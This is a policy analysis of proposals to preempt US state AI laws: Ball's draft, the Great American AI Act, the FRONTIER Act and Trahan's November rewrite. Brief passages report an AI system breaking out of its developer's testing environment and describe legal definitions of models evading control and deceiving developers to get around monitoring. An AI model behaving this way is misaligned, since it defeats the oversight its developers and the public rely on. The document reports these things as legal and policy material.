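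Ball's explanation differs from his statutory text on whether existing state laws would be barred. In the newsletter he writes that states may not enact laws of the four kinds during the three years, which suggests that existing laws are safe. The words "adopt or enforce" in the draft would normally cover existing laws too. But the bar applies only to "new" obligations, and Ball doesn't define the word. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, or obligations that go beyond what common law and older statutes already require. Under the second reading, both Colorado's Act and California's frontier law would count as new.

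The narrower reading fits better with Ball's explanation and with his stated aim of avoiding a patchwork. The wider one better explains why the draft includes the word "enforce", because a ban on adopting new laws would already leave no new laws to enforce. A one-sentence definition of "new" would settle which reading applies. Colorado's Act is hard to classify even on the narrower reading, since the state had passed it when Ball wrote but its duties had not yet begun. If Congress had enacted the draft in late 2025 and courts had read it narrowly, California would have kept its frontier law, while New York and Illinois, which finished theirs later, might have been unable to adopt the disclosure provisions.

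A ban on adopting laws also goes further than the 2025 House moratorium, which barred only enforcement. Under Ball's draft, a legislature could not use the three years to pass a law that would take effect when the bar expired, so the gap in state rules would last somewhat longer than three years.

Ball's draft also has a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors there. The draft imposes no duties on anyone concerning prices or discrimination. Its defenders could answer that barring state laws gives developers a federal right to be free of state duties, which is how the Court has explained the law that deregulated airlines.

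### Ball's argument

Ball argues that states don't need new AI liability laws for the next few years because people harmed by AI can already sue under the common law. He says the common law applies to AI in a way it never did to internet services, which Section 230 of the Communications Act shields from many lawsuits over what their users post. His argument is more persuasive for physical injuries than for the subjects on his list. Someone who loses a job to a biased program will find it hard to sue the program's maker. And many forms of charging customers different prices are legal, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, so a customer who pays more may have no claim.

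Ball thinks there is already enough evidence that frontier models can meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. Nobody knows when these dangers will materialise or how severe they will be, but he considers them large enough to justify modest action. He expects that detailed government rules on reducing the risk would cause more problems than they solved. He therefore wants developers to assess and reduce the risk themselves and tell the public how. Most frontier developers already write such documents, and Ball presents the duty as about the least they could hope to give in exchange for three years of preemption. But if developers give up so little, the states and the public also gain little in exchange for the laws they lose. They would benefit mainly because the practice would become compulsory and extend to laboratories that publish nothing.

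Ball bases his case against state laws partly on uncertainty. He concedes that the country has not agreed on what AI rules should look like, and that this makes it hard to know what to preempt, but he takes it as a reason for everyone to wait. He argues that state laws on discrimination, pricing and mental health might conflict, and that even if they didn't, their number and variety would distract developers and limit the technology. The bar on state laws would lapse after three years, and legislators could then decide with more information.

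The record only modestly supports this argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow, and that only Colorado placed significant requirements on AI development. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas narrowed its own before passing it, and Colorado has since replaced its law. States have thus mostly retreated from discrimination rules without action by Congress. Pricing bills have multiplied, but they apply mostly to sellers, whom Ball's bar doesn't protect.

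He has a better point about laws that would force a developer to change the model itself. An essay on the law blog Notice & Comment argues that training a second frontier model to satisfy one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking, so one state's demands could shape the model everyone uses. A strict duty to prevent discrimination might have this effect. But the essay is about state rules on frontier development, and its argument supports a single set of national frontier rules at least as well as it supports Ball's list.

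### Does the federal law match what the states lose?

Under Bullock's rule that preemption should match what Congress enacts, a comprehensive federal scheme can justify displacing more state law. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on building and operating nuclear plants and laws motivated by concerns about radiation, but the Act left many other state laws on nuclear plants in place. Bullock's example of a poor match is a federal law that sets frontier safety rules and overrides state laws on self-driving cars.

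Ball's draft matches on one of its four subjects, in part on another, and not at all on the remaining two:

| State duties on developers that the bar covers | What the federal law would supply |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | A safety framework and a model specification, mostly from the largest developers |
| Mental health | A published account of measures to protect minors, with no duty to adopt any |
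| Algorithmic discrimination | Nothing new; existing civil rights law continues |
| Algorithmic pricing | Nothing new; existing antitrust and consumer law continues |

Even on disclosure, the federal documents would be only a loose substitute for state law. California's law on disclosing training data could be preempted, but neither federal document is designed to tell the public what a model was trained on.

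Bullock did not apply his rule to Ball's draft in this way, and he thought the draft struck roughly the right balance between overregulation by states and premature preemption by Congress. His main objection was to the "mental health" category. He believed Ball meant to cover laws on using AI to provide therapy, but that the wording would also block many harmless or useful laws on local problems. Ball's limiting the category to duties on developers doesn't answer this objection, because states could still regulate therapists who use AI, and the category would mainly block laws on how companies design chatbots, including what a chatbot does when a teenager mentions suicide. Bullock also thought three years might be too long and suggested that two might be short enough. Three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

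Supporters of the trade can reply that Congress sometimes leaves a subject unregulated on purpose. In passing the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, Congress judged that competition would serve passengers better than federal or state rules. Bullock accepts this kind of preemption when the category is narrow and well understood, and when Congress has decided that neither the federal government nor the states should regulate it.

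Ball's draft only partly meets these conditions. It names its categories, and its opening findings state a preference for lawsuits over prescriptive rules. But Congress had decades of experience with airline fares when it decided in 1978 to stop regulating them. Ball wants a pause for a different reason, which is that Congress doesn't yet know what it thinks about AI. That may be a sensible reason to wait.

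The sunset makes the pause easier to accept, as long as Congress lets the pause expire. Bullock cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act as another example of deliberate deregulation. Congress passed the Act in 1998 to ban state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Congress has more often replaced state rules with a federal rule on the same subject, even when the federal rule was weak. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress overrode the state's law with a far weaker federal labelling standard. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers lobbied for preemption on nutrition labels because they feared a tangle of state rules. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. A comparable deal on algorithmic discrimination would include a federal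 requirement that developers test for it, the kind of prescriptive rule Ball wants to avoid.

The matching rule better supports trading away state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls giving up those laws in exchange for robust federal rules on the same matters "a very reasonable compromise."

### Similar offers from other writers and think tanks

Few others have proposed such a trade, and Ball's proposal seems to be the only one from outside Congress with full statutory text. The policy writer Anton Leicht made the closest proposal about a week later, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He agrees that Congress should preempt more than frontier laws in exchange for frontier safety rules, but he thinks Ball offers too little. Safety advocates already had California's law and saw little risk of losing it, so a federal copy would not persuade them to break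 with the child safety groups and unions that had helped defeat the moratorium. Leicht wants at least fairly hands-off testing of models before release, or minimal regulation of the companies that build them. In return, safety advocates would have to keep other issues out of the federal rules.

Leicht therefore openly rejects the matching rule, for political reasons. He expected voters to care increasingly about jobs and children, and safety advocates to lose influence inside a coalition with other priorities, so he urged them to settle early. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a more prominent issue. Bullock describes it becoming more prominent after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, and senior officials began to discuss oversight of frontier models. That change weakens the case for settling early, but it also makes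 Leicht's demand for testing look more attainable.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours preemption, welcomed the White House's March 2026 proposal in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). But it urged Congress to also set national transparency and disclosure duties for frontier developers, which the proposal lacked. Adding these duties to the White House plan would produce a trade like Ball's, but with much broader preemption. The foundation published no statutory text, so it is unclear which state laws its version would preempt.

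Other think tanks have rejected this kind of trade or proposed alternatives. In its 2025 *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws*, ITIF asked Congress to pass the moratorium on its own and write the federal rules later. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, prefers narrow preemption with strong federal protections, and cites the Clean Air Act as a model because its national standards are a floor.

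Many advocates of preemption were also less concerned with consumer laws than Ball was. A 2025 essay in Lawfare called state bills on frontier models one of the two most troublesome kinds of AI regulation. For people who hold that view, a trade that overrode consumer laws but kept frontier laws would leave in place some of the laws they most object to.

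## What would the House bills on frontier AI take from the states?

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed displacing a different set of state laws from the ones on Ball's list. Their bills would replace the states' frontier safety laws with federal duties on the same subjects and leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The two members published a discussion draft in June 2026 and a bill in July, and Trahan outlined a rewrite on her own in November. Each text would displace fewer state laws than the one before it, but the June draft's preemption would have lasted only three years, while the July bill's has no end date.

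### The Great American AI Act

The June draft took months to negotiate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had long looked for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos moved her to join him. They released the draft on 4 June with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters. In an accompanying op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties". IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests it was no coincidence that the draft came out just after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier law, SB 315.

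Under Section 121, the preemption clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The words "continue in effect" mean that the clause covered existing laws as well as future ones. It also covered AI models of every size. The draft defines a model as the set of weights that a machine learning process calculates from training data, which even a small program that ranks job applicants can have.

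The draft would have let states keep regulating what happens after a model is deployed, and it defines deployment as making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software. It defines a developer as whoever sets the objectives of training or fine-tuning and carries out or directs the work on the model's weights before deployment. So a state could have told employers what to disclose when they used a hiring model, but not told a company how to train one.

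Section 121 exempted:

- laws of general applicability, and any remedy under a state's common law;
- laws on activities that occur when a model is deployed or afterwards, including the distribution, sale or use of products built on it;
- the powers that the act itself gave to states and their attorneys general, and state laws that support those powers.

It had no separate exemption for laws that protect children.

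Trahan's office drew up its own account of the state laws affected. As reported in *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act seeking to freeze state AI* (2026), an article in the online digest Your AI Reference that relied on Roll Call's reporting, the draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and part of SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. It would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The digest's follow-up, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026), lists part of AB 1008, a California privacy law, instead of SB 942. AB 2013 is the only preempted law that both articles list, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also attributes that entry to Trahan's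 office.

The clause does not distinguish between preempted and federalized laws, as the office does, and would have made both groups unenforceable. The groups differ in what Congress offered in their place, which for the three frontier laws was federal duties on the same subjects. For AB 2013, the nearest replacement was a pilot programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create a template for documenting models and their data, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

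### Federal duties in the June draft

Most of the draft's 269 pages had little to do with state law. Three of its four titles dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, largely through grants, studies and new statistics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that the provisions on frontier models mattered most to many companies.

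A developer's duties would have depended on its revenue in the previous year. The act would have covered developers that had earned more than $50 million and had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have had to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers that had earned more than $500 million would also have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent verification organization to check whether they complied with the act and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed these organizations.

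Employers could not have punished workers for reporting violations of federal AI law. A worker who won a complaint would have been entitled to reinstatement and double back pay.

States would have been able to help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and then sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

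The transparency and audit duties and the bar on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors, so those duties would have been in force for only about two of the three years in which states could not enforce their own. The whistleblower section had no expiry date.

### The FRONTIER Act

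The freeze on state laws prompted the letter described above from 203 state lawmakers. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), the lawmakers, nearly half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption altogether. Obernolte and Trahan kept preemption but narrowed its subject in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they and the same four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026.

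In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Peters said he had supported the June draft so that the sponsors could turn it into a better bill. Houchin cited an incident from the same week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's legislative tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

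The sponsors dropped the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and also the whistleblower protections. What remained was a 74-page bill on frontier models, with duties that increase with the size of the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on the intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments of each new or substantially modified frontier model, and they must report critical safety incidents.
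- **Large frontier developers** have also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They must publish and follow a safety framework, commission a yearly audit of whether they followed it, register with the Commerce Department, and regularly send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.
- **Very large frontier developers** have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also retain a licensed independent verification organization.

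Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. Compared with the June draft, the bill covers more developers in its lowest tier, which has no revenue threshold, and fewer in its top tier, which requires the most demanding outside assessments. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

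The duties concern catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It could help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

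A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The sponsors removed the June draft's incident category for a failure of a model's safeguards. They added categories for harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and for a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

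#### Audits and assessments

In the yearly audit of a large developer, the auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with its own framework. The auditor needs no federal licence, but neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

An independent verification organization assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. The organization must report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organization has another seven to say whether it considers that response adequate. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the organization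 must issue a supplementary report within seven days. If it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under this part of the bill, very large developers would not have to retain an organization until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work.

#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft had no similar provision.

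The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for this. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. If the secretary found in writing that the risk exists, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except on constitutional claims.

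Unless the secretary provided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violated an order could be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule does not mention the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes another House bill introduced the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile this power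 with the FRONTIER Act's rule.

For other violations, the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, except for developing or operating a frontier model without registering, where it is $10,000 a day. As in the June draft, state attorneys general who opt in could sue over the transparency, reporting and audit duties, but they would have to give way if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

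### What Section 9 would stop states from doing

Section 9(b) says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a covered subject area. Ball's draft contains nearly the same words, but the subjects are different. In place of discrimination, pricing and mental health, the FRONTIER Act lists three subjects from state frontier laws:

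- **Risk transparency.** States could not require a developer to disclose how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them, or what the tests found. The bar also covers disclosures about a model's characteristics, capabilities, training or deployment, if they relate to catastrophic risk.
- **Auditing and verification.** States could not require outside assessments of a developer's work on catastrophic risk. Nor could they make a developer obtain a certificate, registration or other approval for that purpose before it trains or releases a model, or make it give outside assessors access to the model, its weights or its training data.
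- **Incident reporting.** States could not require developers to report safety or security incidents involving an AI model to any government body. The examples include stolen weights, loss of control and the serious failure of a safeguard. The same goes for other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

The first two subjects are limited to matters connected with catastrophic risk, but the third opens with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which has no such limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that loose drafting might extend the bill to state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers.

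The clause would displace less state law than the June draft because it is tied to catastrophic risk. It covers a state law on disclosing training data only if the disclosure relates to that risk, so it would not obviously reach California's AB 2013. Retaliation against whistleblowers is also not one of the clause's three subjects, which matters because the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

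The bar protects more companies than the bill regulates. Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, unless the company only deploys it. A developer too small to have any federal duties would still be exempt from new state duties on the three subjects.

The savings clauses let states keep:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
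- laws on the use or deployment of AI by deployers and users, including consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, as long as they place no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, train, evaluate or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI, such as rules on age checks, parental controls, sexual content and self-harm;
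- rules on what AI systems state governments buy and how they use them.

The last two items are additions to the June draft's list. That draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, which Section 9 does not mention.

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act also displaces state law, although it is separate from the preemption clause. It would make licensed independent verification organizations immune, under federal and state law, from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. The one exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone injured in such a disaster therefore could not sue the assessor for negligence in a state court. In the June draft, the same immunity would have expired after three years.

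### Does the bar expire, and does it cover existing laws?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no expiry date for either its preemption clause or its federal duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the preemption has no sunset, and it would last until Congress repealed or amended it. The three-year limit that some people attribute to the bill comes from the June draft, which repeated its expiry date in multiple sections.

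States would lose their power over the three subjects on the day the act became law, because the bill sets no delay for Section 9. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and longer to retain verification organizations.

It is less clear whether the bar covers laws already in force. Like Ball's draft, the bill pairs "adopt or enforce" with "new", which it does not define. The June draft avoided this ambiguity with the words "continue in effect", but the sponsors did not keep them.

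Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three state legislatures had already passed those laws when the office wrote the summary. The sponsors therefore meant to displace existing frontier laws, and "new" presumably refers to obligations beyond those in older, general law. However, the summary is not part of the statute, and Section 9 does not say this expressly. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the sponsors' explanation.

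### Trahan's November rewrite

In June 2026, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the first draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that November's elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a new version that meets Carson's objection. It would preempt only weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", according to the summary, which Broadband Breakfast quotes.

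It would also largely remove the problem with the word "new". Whether a state frontier law survived would depend on its strength compared with the federal rules, whatever its date. Somebody would have to compare the two, and a state law might be stricter on audits but looser on incident reports. Broadband Breakfast lists who decides as a question still to watch. Congress could leave that decision to an agency, as it did for real estate closings.

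*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also add federal duties by expanding the reporting of safety incidents and requiring disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to new models while people do little of the work. The July bill already requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but it has no duties specifically about AI systems that help build their successors.

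Trahan had not published bill text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the wording of the floor is unknown. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. They might also face competition from Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act and the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure with its own floor.

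| | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Trahan's rewrite (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Discussion draft | Introduced bill, H.R. 9925 | Summary without bill text |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | New substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Laws less protective than the federal bill |
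| Existing state laws | Displaced | Not settled by the text, but the sponsors aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Survive if more protective |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | Not yet known |
| State laws expressly saved | General laws, common-law remedies, and rules on deployment and use | General laws, rules on deployers and users, protection of minors, and state procurement and use | More protective state laws |
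| Main federal duties | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, licensed audits, and whistleblower protection | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, compliance audits, and licensed assessments of the largest developers | Wider incident reporting, with disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement |
| Federal emergency orders | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model | Not yet known |

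## Can a statute separate rules on building AI from rules on using it?

The June draft and Ball's draft both depend on a line between building a model and using it, and the FRONTIER Act relies on the same line in one of its savings clauses. Some cases are easy. A state that tells a laboratory how to secure its model weights is regulating development, and a state that tells a landlord to explain a rejection is regulating use. Many state laws fall in between, because what a model does in use depends largely on its training.

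Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The law covers a product already in use, and a company might comply by adding a filter that blocks certain replies. If the filter misses too much, the company has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The June draft counts fine-tuning before release as development, so whether the state has regulated use or development depends on which fix works. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* adds that many harms start with choices made during development, so a state that can't regulate development often has to deal with symptoms instead of causes.

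That essay is about the White House's March framework, but its examples are equally hard to classify under the House bills. A state might require a bias audit of training data before a model goes on sale. It might also require developers to report their safety tests without requiring them to run any. It isn't clear whether either law regulates development or deployment. According to the essay, this problem is likely to grow as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, begin to fine-tune their own parameters during use.

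State legislators also tend to regulate AI developers and deployers in one statute. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws put duties on both, or require documents before release about a system that an employer will use later. The states also disagree on who counts as a developer. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, small drafting choices decide whether the word covers a handful of frontier laboratories or nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system. A company can therefore be a developer under state law and a deployer under the federal bill.

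### How courts read preemption clauses

A court applying a preemption clause must decide whether to look at the state law's wording (a facial test) or its effect (a functional test).

The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, preempts a state law that "expressly regulates" such email. Bullock reads this as a facial test, under which a state law is preempted only if it names the federal law's subject and regulates it, so a general trespass law would survive even if an internet provider used it against a spammer. An AI preemption clause with this wording would be easy to apply but easy to evade, since a state could force developers to retrain their models with a statute that never mentioned training.

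The Supreme Court applied a functional test in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had barred slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and from selling their meat. Federal inspectors could pass some of these pigs for slaughter, and the Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states from adding requirements "with respect to" a slaughterhouse's operations. The Court unanimously rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the sales ban, at least, regulated sales rather than operations. In passages Bullock quotes, it held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule on them "just by framing it as a ban on the sale of meat".

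A state could easily write a similar AI law by forbidding businesses to use any frontier model whose developer had not passed an outside safety audit. The law would formally apply to users, but in effect it would require developers to pass the audit. It would probably survive a preemption clause worded like CAN-SPAM's but be preempted under the reasoning in *National Meat*.

The June draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", is narrower than "relating to", which covers any state law with a connection to the subject. Bullock thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates", because a law can regulate development specifically without naming it. He reports that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so courts have no direct precedent. He expects them to apply a functional test, because they have applied one to comparable clauses in federal laws on meat, energy conservation, air pollution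 and trucking. On his reading, a state law would be preempted if it worked mainly to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

This is probably right, though less certain than the meat case suggests. Bullock concedes that the clauses in those precedents are broader, and a court would have to give the word "specifically" some effect. The sponsors' own documents support both readings. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft describes the clause as covering laws "specifically targeting" development, which would spare a law that affected training only incidentally. But her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists part of California's SB 942 as preempted. That law makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video that their systems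 generate, so it regulates what a system produces in use. If the sponsor's own office treats a watermarking rule as regulation of development, a court could easily do the same with a rule on what a chatbot says.

The FRONTIER Act bars "new substantive obligations" that a state imposes on AI developers "with respect to" disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The reference to obligations on developers suggests a facial test, in which a court asks who legally owes the duty. But "with respect to" is looser and also appears in the meat law, so a court could still strike down the imagined ban on using unaudited models. A functional reading would preempt fewer state laws here because the three subjects are narrow. A chatbot rule that forces a company to retrain its model doesn't concern any of them. The word "substantive" probably adds little. It can't exclude duties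 to disclose or report, since the clause would then preempt almost nothing.

### Laws that single out AI

All three texts exempt "generally applicable" laws from preemption. According to Just Security, that phrase has no history in preemption statutes. It may have been inspired by religious freedom cases, in which courts ask whether a law singles out religious conduct. The corresponding question for AI is whether a law singles out AI systems, and the answer depends on how one describes the law.

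Some states require employers that use automated hiring tools to audit them for bias. A court could describe such a law by its purpose, as an application of the discrimination ban that covers every employer, or by its text, as a rule that applies only to AI. According to the essay, the White House framework doesn't specify which description to use. Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act are slightly clearer because they protect general laws that "do not target" AI developers. An audit duty on employers doesn't target developers, but a duty on the company that sells the hiring tool does, even if it serves the same purpose.

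The essay also argues that general law is unlikely to be much use once it is all that remains. It says companies tell legislators that existing law already covers AI, then tell courts that existing law doesn't fit. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law doesn't apply, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Trahan's office lists product liability among the claims that the June draft preserves, but this would not help the plaintiffs if courts accepted the argument that chatbots are services.

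A state legislature could ordinarily respond by amending its liability law to say that a chatbot is a product. But the amendment would single out AI, and Just Security expects general laws to lose their protection when a state amends them to do that. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't preempt the amendment, because product liability isn't one of the Act's three subjects. Under the June draft, a court would have to decide whether liability for a badly designed model specifically regulates its development.

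### Five state measures

The table gives the likely result for five state measures. It assumes that "new" obligations in Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act include those in existing AI laws, which neither text makes clear.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 (training data summaries) | Falls | Probably survives | Probably falls |
| Colorado's SB 189 (automated decisions) | Developers' documents probably fall; deployers' duties survive | Survives | Developers' documents probably fall; deployers' duties survive |
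| Texas's TRAIGA (bans on building AI for certain harmful content) | Probably falls | Survives | Probably survives |
| California's automated decision rules | Rules on training probably fall; rules on use survive | Survive | Mostly survive |
| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Uncertain | Survives | Uncertain |

**AB 2013** is the clearest case under the June draft, because Trahan's office names it. The office objected that the law applies to developers of every size, including startups and open-source developers, while the draft would require transparency mainly at the frontier. The law could still be defended on the grounds that publishing a summary doesn't change how anyone trains a model, and that a developer can publish it at release, when the draft's exemption for deployment begins. Given the sponsor's stated view, a court would probably reject that argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer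 might argue that a training data summary relates to catastrophic risk because it shows whether the model was trained on research on dangerous viruses, but that argument seems weak.

**Colorado's SB 189** is less vulnerable as a whole than Bullock suggests by listing it among the measures that the June draft would "almost certainly" preempt. The deployer's duties apply when a bank or an employer uses a system, and the June draft exempts laws on use. The developer's duty to tell deployers about training data and limitations is more vulnerable. It resembles AB 2013 but has a smaller audience, so it would probably be preempted too. A court would then have to decide whether to strike only that duty, as courts commonly do when the rest of a statute can stand alone. Ball removes this doubt with the words "to the extent", which limit preemption to the offending duty.

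The FRONTIER Act would not preempt SB 189, because documents for banks and employers have no connection with catastrophic risk. It might have preempted part of Colorado's original Act, whose duty to warn the attorney general about discrimination could have counted as reporting a "safety" incident. The state has since repealed that duty.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing one with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. These provisions are rules about development on their face, whichever test is used, and Bullock considers them almost certain to be preempted under the June draft. Trahan's office says the draft preserves laws on child sexual abuse material, but it mentions them as an example of general laws, and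 the Texas provisions single out AI. If the provisions were preempted, Texas could still prosecute a person who made or shared such material, but it could not use them against the company that built the tool.

The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that. Houchin said the draft preserved the ability of states and parents to protect children (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Where the Texas rules cover material involving children, they would survive the FRONTIER Act for two separate reasons. They require no disclosure, audit or report, and the bill has a separate exemption for protecting minors. They also fall outside Ball's four subjects, unless a court read "mental health" broadly enough to cover them.

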